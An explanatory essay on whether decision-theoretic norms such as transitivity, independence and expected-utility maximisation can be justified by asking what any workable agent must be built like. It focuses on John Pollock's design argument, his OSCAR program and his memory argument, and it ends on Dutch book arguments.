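# Can the norms of rational choice be derived from the problem of building an agent?

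## The norms in question and the argument from design

Theories of rational choice concern what an agent should believe and do, given its evidence and aims. An agent here is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. The best-known such theory is decision theory. Its norms are norms of coherence, which require an agent's beliefs and preferences to fit together, whatever their content. For example, someone whose chief aim in life is to collect bus timetables can satisfy these norms.

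The design argument is one answer to why anyone should obey the norms of rational choice. According to this argument, logic and limited resources leave only one workable way to build an agent that reliably pursues its goals, and the norms describe that way. A norm holds because every workable design for such an agent must follow it. The philosopher John Pollock stated the argument most explicitly, in *Rational Cognition*. It may well succeed for some norms and fail for others, so the norms are described first.

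### The norms

Consistency of belief is the simplest of these norms. An agent should not believe at once that the shop is open, that it closes on Mondays and that today is Monday. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, distinguishes the requirement that beliefs fit the evidence from the requirement that they fit one another, and logic spells out only the second. On her account, the rules for preference play the same role in choice, because one can check whether an agent obeys them without asking what it wants.

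Most beliefs come in degrees, and the norm for these degrees is that they should obey the rules of probability. No degree is below zero, and anything certain has a degree of one. If two things cannot both happen, the degree for "one or the other" is the sum of their degrees. A forecaster who is 60 per cent confident of rain tomorrow and 60 per cent confident of no rain breaks these rules, since the two figures should add up to 100 per cent.

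Completeness and transitivity are norms for preferences. Completeness requires that, of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Both norms are disputed. Against completeness, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of ranking two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Someone with no view on which is better has not obviously made a mistake. Against transitivity, a buyer who compares cars A and B on speed, B and C on safety, and A and C on looks may end up with preferences that are not transitive. The philosopher John Broome replies that how good a fully described option is does not depend on what it is compared with, so judgements about which car is better have to be transitive.

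Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should prefer a coin toss between tea and juice to a coin toss between coffee and juice. The juice is common to both gambles, so it gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

The last norm covers choice under uncertainty in general. Give each possible outcome a number, its utility, for how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and the norm is to choose an option whose expected utility is highest. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has a case small enough to work by hand. A lottery ticket carries an 80 per cent chance of nothing and a 20 per cent chance of £1,000; the alternative is £100 for certain. In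 money the ticket is worth £200 on average. But suppose the agent's utilities are 0 for nothing, 1 for £100 and 4 for £1,000, because the first hundred pounds matter more to it than the tenth hundred. Then:

- ticket: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 4 = 0.8
- sure £100: 1 × 1 = 1

The agent should take the £100. Had its utility for £1,000 been 6, the ticket would have scored 1.2 and won.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

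In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get this last norm out of simpler ones. Their subject was preference among lotteries, options that yield given outcomes with given probabilities. Write A ≼ B for "the agent finds B at least as good as A", A ~ B for indifference, and {pA, (1−p)C} for a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. The modern statement has four axioms:

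- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≼ B or B ≼ A.
- Transitivity: if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C.
- Continuity: if A ≼ B ≼ C, then for some probability p, {pA, (1−p)C} ~ B.
- Independence: if A ≼ B, then for any C and any p, {pA, (1−p)C} ≼ {pB, (1−p)C}.

Continuity is the only new norm here. It rules out treating any outcome as so bad that even the smallest chance of it isn't worth taking for a modest gain. Many people say they would never risk death for $10, yet they cross the road to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death. According to the HET Website's *The Early Debates*, the 1944 list lacked independence; the economist Jacob Marschak proposed it in 1950, and Paul Samuelson proposed it separately in 1952.

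The theorem concerns an agent's preferences over all the lotteries that can be built from a finite set of outcomes. The preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u that assigns each outcome a number such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

In outline, the proof assigns utility 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. Continuity implies that the agent is indifferent between each outcome in between and some gamble between the worst and the best. The outcome's utility is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. For example, if Amsterdam is the agent's worst holiday and Cardiff its best, and it is indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has utility 3/4. Independence implies that replacing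 every prize in a lottery with its matching gamble makes the lottery no better or worse. If the agent also treats a lottery over lotteries as the equivalent simple lottery, the result is a single gamble between the worst and best outcomes. The chance of the best outcome in this gamble equals the expected utility of the original lottery. Since the agent prefers a greater chance of the best outcome, it prefers lotteries with higher expected utility.

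In this setting the probabilities are given with the options, but some agents must supply their own, like a mountaineer wondering about tomorrow's weather. The statistician Leonard Savage extended the result to such agents in 1954. He derived both a utility function and a probability function for the agent's degrees of belief from a longer list of axioms.

This proof is about representation and does not show that anyone ought to satisfy the axioms. The theorem does not apply to an agent whose preferences run in a circle, so it gives no grounds for criticising that agent. In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg (2011) stress a second gap, which is that an agent whose choices look like those of an expected-utility maximiser need not be one. They point out that a bank machine can be represented as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but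 it is still a bank machine. In their example, drinking the whisky in front of him has the highest expected utility for Jones, but he pours it down the sink. He still meets every demand of the axioms as long as his choices match those of some possible maximiser with different desires.

The same goes for degrees of belief. Suppose we replace each of an agent's probabilities p, except certainty, with 1/(1−p) − 2. One half becomes 0, three quarters becomes 2, and zero becomes −1. The new numbers break the rules of probability, yet they rank everything in the same order and can go with exactly the same preferences. This matters to a designer because an argument about which choices an agent must make can establish, at most, that the agent is representable as a maximiser with probabilistic beliefs, not that it must contain anything that stores probabilities or computes averages.

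### The usual defences

An older defence of expected utility appealed to the long run. A bet that costs 40p and pays £1 on heads gains 10p a toss on average, and over enough tosses someone who keeps buying it will almost certainly come out ahead. Buchak reports that such arguments have fallen out of favour. Easwaran (2014) gives two reasons in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*. A sequence of choices can be good overall and still contain bad ones, and no finite sequence turns a likely gain into a certain one. One still has to weigh a high chance of a small gain against a small chance of a large loss, which is what the norm was meant to settle.

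Most defenders now argue for the axioms instead, often by saying that they are evident once one understands them. But they were not evident to everyone. Moscati (2016), in *Retrospectives*, recounts that Samuelson was a severe critic of expected utility before he proposed the independence axiom. Some axioms also have a different origin. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey wrote that one axiom in his own system "is there because we need it".

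The other common defence is intuition about cases. Pollock thinks that decision theory ultimately rests on it: as an undergraduate he did not find the rule obvious, and one comes to accept it, he holds, by reflecting on examples of deliberation. Meacham and Weisberg also favour this modest course, on which one argues for the norms much as one argues in ethics. The trouble is that some cases point the other way. The most famous is the economist Maurice Allais's, here in the version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, with one ticket out of a hundred deciding the prize:

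| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1, since it makes no sense to them to risk getting nothing when they could have $2,400 for certain. Many of the same people prefer L3 to L4, since they will probably get nothing either way. But within each pair the last column is the same, and independence requires ignoring it. The two choices are then identical, yet these people choose differently. No assignment of utilities to the sums of money fits both preferences. One can rescue the norm by redescribing the outcomes, so that "$0 after turning down a sure thing" is worse than plain "$0", but if such redescription is unrestricted, the norm will forbid very little. Both independence and the preferences that violate it are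 intuitively attractive.

Pollock has a more general worry about intuition, which he compares to a speaker's ear for grammar. People know how to reason, mostly without being able to state the rules, and they can feel when a piece of reasoning breaks them. Intuitions about rationality come from this sense. If so, they are good evidence about the rules humans reason by, but no evidence that those rules could not have been different. Pollock therefore asks, "What would be wrong with a cognitive agent that worked differently?"

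### From prediction to design

To answer it, Pollock adopts what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the design stance, which explains a system by asking what its job is and what that job requires. Dennett introduced the idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971) as a method of prediction. Anyone who knows what a typewriter's bell is for can predict that it will ring as the carriage nears the margin, without knowing what the bell is made of. Someone playing against a chess computer may have to go further, assuming that the design is good and expecting the best move. In *Taking the Design Stance to Language and Intentionality* (1990), the computer scientist John McCarthy moved the idea towards construction by suggesting that we imagine ourselves designing language to do what it does for its users. Pollock uses the stance as a source of justification.

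An example from Hitchcock (1999), in *John L. Pollock's theory of rationality*, brings out the difference. That a car should go left when the driver turns the wheel left is a description of how cars normally work. Whether a car should have a steering wheel at all, with a driver who faces forward and sits off centre, is a question about design. Intuitions about rational choice, on Pollock's view of them, are of the first kind. The design argument is an attempt to answer the second kind of question for minds. It has four premises:

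1. There is a design specification that any goal-directed agent must meet: a statement of what the agent must achieve, in which environments and with what resources.
2. Logic and feasibility limit the designs that can meet it.
3. Every design that survives these limits has feature N.
4. A feature that all workable designs share is thereby a norm of rational choice.

It follows that N is a norm of rational choice. N stands for any proposed norm, and the argument must be made separately for each one. If N is the norm of having transitive preferences, the usual support for premise 3 is the money pump, a sequence of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off for certain. If N is the norm of comparing the expected utilities of all possible actions, premise 2 counts against it. There are infinitely many possible actions, as Pollock observes, and no real agent can go through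 them. Such limits on time, memory, computation or information are feasibility constraints.

Premise 1 is questionable because it is unclear what every agent must achieve. An animal's goal is better described as spreading its genes than as surviving, and neither goal suits a kamikaze robot. Pollock accepts that no goal is privileged, but replies that much the same equipment helps with very different goals: a rich system of mental representation, an ability to reason and revise conclusions, and long-range planning. This is plausible, but it would take a separate argument to show that transitivity and independence are also useful for nearly every goal. Pollock's article *The Phylogeny of Rationality* (1993) gives a more neutral specification, on which a system of cognition is good to the extent that it is likely to bring about situations the agent likes.

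The first three premises concern what one can build. Only the fourth mentions norms, so whatever authority the conclusion has must enter there.

### Three things "forced" can mean

A forced feature is one that every design meeting the specification shares, rather than one good option among several. The strength of the claim that a feature is forced depends on whether and how designs without it have been ruled out.

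Agents that lack a given feature may be impossible. Pollock's example is a reasoner that must look up a rule, and form a justified belief about how it applies, before drawing any conclusion. Forming that belief is itself reasoning, so it requires another rule, and the reasoner never starts. Any agent that reasons must therefore follow some rules without consulting them. Showing that a feature is necessary in this sense takes a proof, and a single working design without the feature would refute the claim.

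A design's features may also be forced in a weaker sense, because other designs are possible but inferior. One design beats another if it does at least as well in every environment in the specification and better in some. If only one design is unbeaten, its features are forced in this sense. The result depends on the specification. Two designs may each do better in different environments, so that neither beats the other and only the features they share are forced. It is also not obvious what "better" should mean when results depend partly on luck.

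Or there may be only one design that anyone has thought of. Pollock's wording often commits him only to this, as when he writes of "only one obvious way" to solve a problem. He also grants that design problems need not have a single solution, or even a single best one. According to psychological evidence he cites, humans have to learn the rule that from "if P then Q" and "not Q" one may infer "not P". An artificial agent with that rule built in would differ from us without being irrational. Failure to find an alternative is some evidence that none exists, and the evidence is stronger the longer and harder people have looked. But premise 4 is hard to believe on this reading, because a rule cannot become binding on every agent merely because engineers have not yet thought of an alternative.

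## Pollock's derivation of a rational agent from its specification

Pollock worked out the design argument in *The Phylogeny of Rationality*, his 1995 book *Cognitive Carpentry* and the drafts of *Rational Cognition*. He starts with a short specification, an agent that can make its situation more to its own liking. He then looks for the problems a builder would run into and adds a part to the design for each one. He wrote a computer program, OSCAR, to test the resulting design.

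### The loop and the agents below it

Pollock calls the basic design the doxastic-conative loop, after the Greek word for opinion and the Latin word for trying. The agent has beliefs about its surroundings, and it likes or dislikes the situation it believes it is in. When it dislikes something, it acts to change it. The action alters the surroundings, the agent forms new beliefs, and the cycle starts again.

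Pollock assumes the loop. He defines a cognitive agent as one that runs it and takes rationality to concern only such agents, so beliefs and likings are part of the specification from the start. But he also explains what simpler agents lack. Hitchcock recounts that *Cognitive Carpentry* orders agents from simplest to most sophisticated. The simplest agent has only reflexes. It reacts to what it perceives and never learns, so it can cope only with the kinds of danger that its builder has already met or that arose during its evolution. The next agent acquires new reflexes through conditioning. It needs some built-in likes and dislikes, because otherwise nothing could reward or punish it. A more sophisticated agent has beliefs, so it can react to its picture of the world and not only to what it perceives at the moment. The most sophisticated agent uses its beliefs and its likes and dislikes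 to work out what to do, whether it is considering a single act or a plan that takes a lifetime.

How sophisticated an agent must be depends on its environment. Pollock has in mind a complex and uncooperative one. In a small and predictable environment, a long enough list of reflexes would work just as well.

Pollock argues that a builder cannot save a part by having the agent decide what to believe in the same way as it decides what to do. To decide what to do, an agent must already have beliefs about its situation, and if it had to decide on each of those first, it would never begin. Belief and choice also call for different treatment of ties. If Jones says that it is raining and Smith, whom you trust equally, says that it isn't, you should suspend judgement. But the donkey in the medieval tale, which starved halfway between two equally good bales of hay because it could not choose, should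 have picked one. The regress argument proves that the design is impossible, and the donkey example adds a good practical objection, since an agent that suspended action at every tie would sometimes do nothing when doing anything would be better.

### Fast routines

Reasoning is slow because it goes one step at a time. An agent that had to reason about what to do with its hand on a hot stove would be badly burned before it reached a conclusion. So any agent in a dangerous world needs routines that turn an input straight into a belief or an action, which Pollock calls Q&I ("quick and inflexible") modules. A person catching a baseball, for example, uses one instead of calculating the ball's path. *The Architecture of Epistemic Cognition*, a chapter of Pollock's *Rational Cognition*, explains that these modules are fast because they rely on assumptions about the world. The baseball module works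 as long as nothing gets in the ball's way. If the ball is going to bounce off a telephone pole, the catcher has to wait and see where it goes next.

Inflexible routines need something to correct them, and reasoning does this. In a lecture slide, *Rational Agents*, Pollock describes a rational agent as a bundle of such routines with reasoning on top. Reasoning handles cases for which the agent has no routine and overrules a routine that has gone wrong. An agent could do without reasoning, and he thinks it quite possible that many fairly sophisticated animals do. But he holds that when an agent has both, reasoning should take precedence if there is time.

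The case for fast routines is strong because it requires only that some dangers arise too fast for step-by-step reasoning to deal with. Better hardware would not remove the advantage, since parallel processes would still be quicker. It is less clear that reasoning should always override these routines, because reasoning can mislead, as when people conclude that black is due after a run of reds. According to *The Architecture of Epistemic Cognition*, most people who resist this gambler's fallacy do so because experience has taught them that such thinking gets them into trouble, though they could not say exactly what is wrong with it. Pollock counts this as reasoning too, since the agent is reasoning about which of its own inferences to trust. The norm is therefore weaker than it first looked, and requires only that the agent go with whichever process it has better reason to rely on.

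### Conclusions that the agent can take back

An agent knows very little about the world. *OSCAR* (Pollock 2007) gives the example of someone who wants to adopt a kitten. This person knows a little about a few of the world's kittens and nothing about the rest, yet manages to choose one. Almost nothing useful follows by strict logic from so little knowledge. The agent must therefore reason defeasibly, which means that it must draw conclusions that its evidence makes likely but doesn't guarantee, and be ready to withdraw them if it learns more.

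New information can defeat a conclusion in two ways. Suppose an object looks red, and the agent infers that it is red. If a trustworthy person then says it is white, the agent has a reason to believe it is not red. If the agent instead discovers that a red lamp is shining on it, the object's looking red is no longer a reason to believe it is red, though it may still be.

Pollock adds that an agent may have to change its mind even when it has learnt nothing new. The logician Alonzo Church proved that, in the ordinary logic of "all" and "some", no mechanical procedure can always determine whether a conclusion follows from given premises. The agent therefore cannot rule out every objection before it accepts a conclusion, because the search for objections might never end. It has to accept conclusions based on the arguments it has found so far and reconsider them when it finds another. An agent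 with a much simpler logic could check for every objection first, but it could not understand modern science and mathematics. This is about as close as Pollock comes to a forced feature in the strict sense, because any agent whose specification includes this logic and a finite amount of time has to accept conclusions provisionally.

By the same theorem, no procedure can always determine whether a set of beliefs in this logic is consistent, so no agent that uses the logic can guarantee that it meets the norm of consistency. Pollock's alternative is to limit the effects of inconsistency. A scientist may keep a promising theory that conflicts with something else she believes, expecting to resolve the conflict later. Her beliefs are inconsistent, but she draws no conclusions from the contradiction. *The Architecture of Epistemic Cognition* treats this as a sensible way to work and even as the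 best response to the liar paradox, the puzzle raised by the sentence "This sentence is false."

When the agent does notice a conflict, it can often resolve it rather than just contain it. In a lottery with a million tickets, the agent has an excellent reason to believe of each ticket that it will lose, but it knows that one will win, so these beliefs cannot all be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The OSCAR Project*, the program is built to treat these reasons as defeating one another, because they are equally good and jointly contradict a known fact. OSCAR therefore does not believe of any ticket that it will lose.

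Pollock departs further from the usual norms on degrees of belief. Suppose an engineer combines a hundred pieces of information to work out the size of a girder, each 99 per cent likely to be right. If they are independent, the chance that all are right is only about 37 per cent. If a conclusion had to be probable before anyone could accept it, nobody could build a bridge. As Hitchcock reports, Pollock concludes that the strength of a reason is not a probability. On his rule, a conclusion is as well supported as the weakest link in the argument for it, so the engineer's result has the same support as each piece of information.

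This account must be incomplete, because an engineer who took bets on such results at odds of 99 to 1 would soon be ruined. Pollock's agent avoids this by treating probabilities as facts about the world, separate from the strength of its reasons. It has beliefs about these probabilities and uses them in planning. His design argument still does not establish the norm that degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability, and if anything it counts against that norm. Hitchcock finds it curious that Pollock never answers the standard argument for the norm, which is that anyone who violates it will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss.

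An agent cannot know all the probabilities it might want, either. With just 300 simple propositions, a complete list would have 2^300 entries. Pollock proposes that the agent fill the gaps with default estimates. Suppose 60 per cent of people with Bernard's symptoms have a certain disease. The figure rises to 80 per cent for those who test positive on one test and to 75 per cent for those who test positive on another. Bernard tests positive on both. The rules of probability alone allow any answer between 0 and 1, but Pollock's formula gives 0.889. Assuming that the tests are independent of each other, both among people with the disease and among those without it, gives the same figure. The agent keeps this estimate until it finds a reason to think that the tests are connected.

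### Goals, plans and intentions

The agent now has beliefs and knows how much it likes its situation. Pollock points out in *Evaluative Cognition* that, in all but the simplest worlds, it cannot choose by the most direct method, which is to list every state the world could be in, give each a value and work out the best action for each. Programs known as Markov decision planners use this method. If 300 yes-or-no facts matter, there are 2^300 states, or about 10^90, while the universe contains perhaps 10^78 elementary particles. There are also too many possible plans for the agent to think them up at random and value each one.

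Pollock's solution is to give the agent goals. The agent picks out a few features of the world that it would like to change and looks only for plans that change them. It can presume that a plan that achieves a goal is worth carrying out, but the presumption may be wrong. For example, if someone's goal is a dish of vanilla ice cream and a friend offers it on condition that he eat a dill pickle first, eating the pickle to get the ice cream achieves the goal but is still a bad plan.

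Goals are a good way for an agent to deal with having too many possible states to list, but there is at least one other. A chess program also faces more positions than it could list, and many such programs manage without goals like winning a bishop. They look some moves ahead and score the positions they reach. The number of states rules out a complete list, but it doesn't settle whether an agent should narrow its search with goals or with a quick estimate of how good each situation is. Goals have the advantage when the benefit lies many steps away.

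A plan that the agent has adopted is an intention. Intentions need a place of their own in the design because plans interact. Suppose you plan to visit a friend this afternoon and then an urgent errand comes up. You could do both, but the visit would be too rushed to enjoy, so the best course is to adopt the errand and drop the visit in one step. Pollock infers that what the agent should evaluate is a change to its whole set of plans. (It should look for a good change, he thinks, since it can never know that it has found the best.)

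He also thinks that desires cannot be the agent's final standard. A woman longs to travel abroad, saves up, goes, and finds that the flights bore her and the food disgusts her. Her desire was in effect a prediction that she would like travelling, and the prediction was wrong. If she went on wanting to travel after finding this out, we would think her irrational. So besides desires the agent needs a way to tell how much it likes the situation it is in, and this liking is the last court of appeal. It needs correcting in one respect only, for false beliefs: a machine that made someone believe he had found a unified theory of physics would make him content, but what he wanted was to find one. The complete design, as Hitchcock lists it, has seven kinds of state:

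- beliefs
- liking for the present situation
- liking for particular features, such as Greek food, which saves the agent from working out afresh what it will enjoy
- desires that set goals
- desires for the means to a goal
- desires to do something now
- intentions.

Hitchcock, in *Pollock on Practical Reasoning*, thinks this much better than the traditional scheme of beliefs and desires, but he objects to how the agent chooses its actions. Pollock's agent does whatever it most wants to do at that moment, and if it judges that a desire is bad for it, the desire is supposed to fade. Hitchcock's counterexample is someone who must ration a limited supply of food and water to survive. He may have a fierce desire to drink now and only a weak desire to wait. It would be rational for him to overrule the desire to drink even though it is as strong as ever. Pollock could reply that in a fully rational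 agent the desire would have weakened. But then there are two workable designs, one in which judgement weakens bad desires and one in which it overrules them, and the specification does not determine which one to build.

Hitchcock also complains that the agent cannot communicate with other agents, belongs to no groups that make decisions together, and gives weight to other people's welfare only as far as it happens to care about it. If a parent is indifferent to whether his baby is healthy or sick, nothing in the design gives grounds for criticising him. Hitchcock writes that "morally speaking, Pollock's 'rational agent' is a monster." Pollock was aware of these omissions. He remarks that people usually study agents in isolation, and that moral constraints are presumably a solution to the problem of getting agents to cooperate.

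The complaint is about the specification. Someone building an agent to live among others would face problems that do not arise for a solitary agent, such as whom to believe and how to make promises that others will trust. Some of the parts that solve these problems might also be forced on the builder, and some might conflict with the solitary design. For example, an agent that always does what it expects to like best will find it hard to keep a promise once keeping it has become unpleasant.

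### Human and generic rationality

Pollock distinguishes human rationality from generic rationality because some features of the human mind could have been different. Human rationality consists of the rules that people try to follow when they think. Generic rationality belongs to any agent that solves the design problem to which the human mind is one solution. For example, humans have to learn to infer "not P" from "if P then Q" and "not Q", but this is an arbitrary design choice and a feature of human rationality alone.

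*Rational Cognition* contains other examples. When people see a book, they come to believe that there is a book, usually without thinking about how things look to them. *The Architecture of Epistemic Cognition* allows that an agent could instead form a belief about its own visual experience each time and reason from that. This would work, but it would waste effort. People also don't count a belief as justified merely because it has popped into their heads. An agent whose beliefs never arose from wishful thinking could perhaps trust every belief until it found a reason not to. Pollock wonders why a designer would make an agent capable of wishful thinking at all, and admits that he doesn't know.

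Other features do hold for every agent. For example, any rule that guides reasoning must depend on states inside the agent. The instruction "Trust your eyes whenever they are in fact reliable" is useless because an agent has access only to its evidence about whether they are reliable.

Pollock's method is to ask of each feature whether a working agent could lack it. He does not ask this directly about most of the norms of choice. For instance, he never argues that an agent with circular preferences could not work. He does, however, give an argument about how an agent must store its values, and this has consequences for its preferences.

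### The memory argument

Economists usually take preferences as basic and derive numerical utilities from them, since people can tell which of two things they prefer but cannot put a number on how much they want each. Pollock argues that it is impossible to build an agent that works this way, storing a ranking of possible situations and calculating everything else from it, because the ranking would not fit in the agent's memory.

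Suppose again that 300 yes-or-no facts describe the world. A situation is any combination of them, such as "it is raining, I have an umbrella and the shop is shut". The agent cannot rank every combination, so Pollock tries to reduce the number it has to rank.

The agent might leave out all situations to which it is indifferent. If only 30 of the 300 features matter to it, this hardly helps, because almost every combination contains at least one of the 30. The agent might then leave out any combination that differs from a shorter one only by features that do not matter. If it likes having an umbrella in the rain and does not care whether it is Tuesday, it need not store "umbrella, rain, Tuesday" separately. This leaves only combinations of the 30 features. Pollock counts the presence and the absence of each feature as separate items, which makes 60 items and 2^60 combinations, or about 10^18.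 (He gives the figure as 8 × 10^19, but the error does not affect the argument.) He cites an estimate that human memory holds around 10^9 bits. He adds that at least 150 features must matter to a real person, which gives 2^300 combinations.

The agent could instead store a number for each item and add these numbers to find the value of a combination. With 150 features, it needs about 300 numbers. Pollock calls this "the difference between the trivial and the impossible".

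His count is too high, since it includes combinations in which a feature is both present and absent. If each feature can be present, absent or unmentioned, there are 3^150 combinations. That is still hopeless:

| What the agent stores | 30 features that matter | 150 features that matter |
|---|---|---|
| A ranking, by Pollock's count | 2^60, about 10^18 | 2^300, about 2 × 10^90 |
| A ranking, without impossible combinations | 3^30, about 2 × 10^14 | 3^150, about 4 × 10^71 |
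| A number for each item | 60 | 300 |
| A number for each item and each possible pair | 1,800 | 45,000 |

A ranking does not allow the same shortcut, because one cannot add ranks. Suppose an agent ranks ice cream above a sandwich and a sandwich above an apple. Whether it prefers the ice cream to the sandwich and apple together depends on how much better the ice cream is, which the ranking does not show.

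Pollock says explicitly that the saving depends on values being mostly additive. Ice cream after a dill pickle is worth less than the sum of their separate values, so the agent must store that combination as an exception, which it can then use in further calculations. Suppose ice cream is worth 5, ice cream after a pickle 1, and ice cream with chocolate sauce 8, while pickle and sauce are worth nothing by themselves. To value ice cream with sauce after a pickle, the agent adds 1 and 8 and subtracts 5, because both figures include the ice cream, and gets 4. If that is wrong, it stores the correct value as another exception.

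The last row of the table shows that the method still works with many exceptions, provided each involves only a few features. An agent with 150 features could store a separate value for every pair and still need only 45,000 numbers. The method would no longer save storage if the values of large combinations were commonly unrelated to those of their parts, because the list of exceptions would then grow as long as the ranking it was meant to replace.

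Pollock defends the additivity assumption by appealing to how we reason about causes. If two things each tend to improve the agent's situation, the agent can reasonably expect both improvements when they occur together, unless it knows that one interferes with the other. This default is sensible, but how often it is right depends on what the agent likes and on its surroundings. Additivity is therefore one more item in the specification, and it probably holds for most agents we would want to build.

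### What the stored numbers settle

Even when values are additive, the argument may not show that numbers are more basic than preferences. The philosopher Armin Schulz, in *Preferences vs. Desires* (2015), argued that considerations of efficiency do not settle which of the two kinds of state is fundamental. Preferences can also be stored compactly. An agent could store its 150 features in order of importance and compare two situations by the most important feature on which they differ, much as a dictionary orders words by the first letter that differs. It would need 150 entries and no arithmetic, and it could compare any two complete situations. This design would use little memory, but it would choose poorly for most purposes, since no quantity of lesser goods could make up for the loss of a greater one. The memory argument does establish that an agent must calculate most of its preferences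 from something shorter than a list of them. It does not follow that this must be a set of numbers unless the agent also has to trade many small goods against a large one.

If the agent does use numbers, two of the norms follow almost immediately. An agent that gives every situation a number and prefers the higher has complete preferences, because any two numbers are either equal or unequal, and transitive ones, because "greater than" is transitive. This argument differs from the usual one, that an agent with circular preferences would lose money, because it applies even if the agent never meets anyone who would exploit it. The agent still has to store its preferences somehow, and a single scale of value takes little memory.

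The support weakens when the numbers are imprecise, as they probably are in people. Since people can't introspect a number for how much they like something, Pollock suggests that they represent values the way they represent lengths. We can see that one line is about twice as long as another without measuring either, and we can draw a figure whose area is roughly the average of three irregular shapes. Similarly, we can tell whether we like one thing a lot better than another or only a little better. But an agent with such a rough scale may be unable to tell a value of 5.0 from 5.1, or 5.1 from 5.2, and still be able to tell 5.0 from 5.2. It will then be indifferent between the values in each of the first two pairs but not between those in the third, so its indifference is not transitive.

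The stored numbers do not establish the rule of maximising expected utility. Pollock does not claim that they do. He says at the outset that he assumes plans should be evaluated in a broadly decision-theoretic way, and this is one of his reasons for wanting numbers at all. His memory argument concerns the value of situations that are fully described, with no uncertainty about which of them will come about. Suppose that plan A leads with equal chances to a situation worth 10 or to one worth 0, and plan B leads for certain to a situation worth 4. Three agents with exactly the same numbers in memory might choose as follows:

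- An agent that averages the stored values gets 5 for A and 4 for B, and chooses A.
- An agent that looks only at the worst that could happen gets 0 for A and 4 for B, and chooses B.
- An agent that takes the square root of each value before averaging gets about 1.6 for A and 2 for B, and chooses B.

All three save the same amount of memory. The agent that takes square roots even satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, with the square roots as its utilities. Their theorem derives utilities from the agent's preferences among gambles. Pollock's numbers record how much each feature contributes to a situation, and limits on memory give no reason for those numbers to match the utilities.

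### Only apparent or only possible

Pollock is sometimes careful about how much he claims to have shown. In the abstract of *The Phylogeny of Rationality*, he calls the parts of the design the only "apparent" solutions to the problems a builder faces. Elsewhere he claims more, especially when he asks where the stored values come from.

In *Evaluative Cognition*, Pollock answers by elimination. Suppose we want an agent to value democracy. It must first have the concept, which it could hardly have without knowing a good deal about the world. Building this knowledge in would be an enormous task, and the agent would be helpless in any world that differed from the one we had described. So it must learn the concept before it can value democracy. It cannot get the value from the facts it has learnt, since no one has given a plausible account of how an agent could discover what is good by investigation.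 The value must spread by association from likings that need no complex concepts, such as those produced by hunger and pain. Pollock writes that conditioning seems to be "the only possible mechanism", and he concludes that all sophisticated agents in unrestricted surroundings must evaluate their situations in this way.

Pollock's argument by elimination omits one alternative, which is to copy what one agent has learnt into another. A builder could let one agent learn what democracy is, copy its memory into a second agent and set the value of democracy there directly. The second agent would have the concept without having learnt it, and it could go on learning if the world turned out to be different. This option was easy to overlook when builders had to write out an agent's knowledge by hand, but engineers now routinely copy trained neural networks. Pollock had been less strict in *Cognitive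 Carpentry*, where, according to Hitchcock, he remarks that a rational agent could have likings for features as its basic values, provided that it could measure and combine them.

Pollock also meant OSCAR to guard against leaving out whole parts that a working system would need. He complains that philosophers overlook such parts when they test their theories on examples simple enough to think through in an armchair. His own theories almost never worked as expected when he first ran them. In *Cognitive Carpentry*, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that any correct theory of rationality must be possible to implement.

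OSCAR runs as an endless loop. It keeps a queue of things to think about, ordered by priority, and takes the next from the top. New items come from its senses, from its own conclusions and from questions that arise as it plans. While planning to make a peanut butter sandwich, it may discover that it doesn't know where the peanut butter is and have to find out. It reasons forwards from what it knows and backwards from the questions it is trying to answer until the two meet. This made it efficient enough to solve one of the harder exercises from a logic textbook in under a tenth of a second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, however, that it could use only elementary logic and had been tried on fairly simple puzzles. Development stopped for a time after Pollock's death, until Kevin O'Neill revived the program.

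A working program is good evidence that a design is possible, but it cannot show that no other design would work, which the third premise of the design argument requires. OSCAR does not yet provide even that evidence of possibility for choice under uncertainty. By 2007 Pollock had built a planner that could find ways to reach a goal, but he was still designing the one that would weigh plans by their probabilities and values.

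## Whether avoiding sure loss forces coherence

Pollock ruled out some designs because they would not fit in memory. Decision theorists more often try to rule out a design by showing that it would lose something for certain. If a stranger could exploit an agent's beliefs or preferences to take its money however things turn out, and a differently built agent would have kept the money, the first agent has a design fault. Defenders of coherence hold that all incoherent agents, and only those, have this fault. If they are right, coherence is a forced feature under any specification that forbids sure losses.

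### Dutch books

Take the forecaster who is 60 per cent confident of rain tomorrow and 60 per cent confident of no rain. Suppose she treats her confidence in an event as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens. A bookmaker sells her a ticket on rain and a ticket on no rain for 60p each. She pays £1.20 and gets back £1, because exactly one ticket pays out, so she loses 20p whatever the weather. If she had been 40 per cent confident of each, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets from her for 80p in total and collected £1.

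The general result goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician Bruno de Finetti. If an agent will buy or sell tickets at prices equal to its degrees of belief, and those degrees break the rules of probability, then some set of tickets guarantees it a loss. Vineberg (2016), in *Dutch Book Arguments*, notes that Ramsey mentioned this only in passing, and that people have argued ever since about what he meant it to show.

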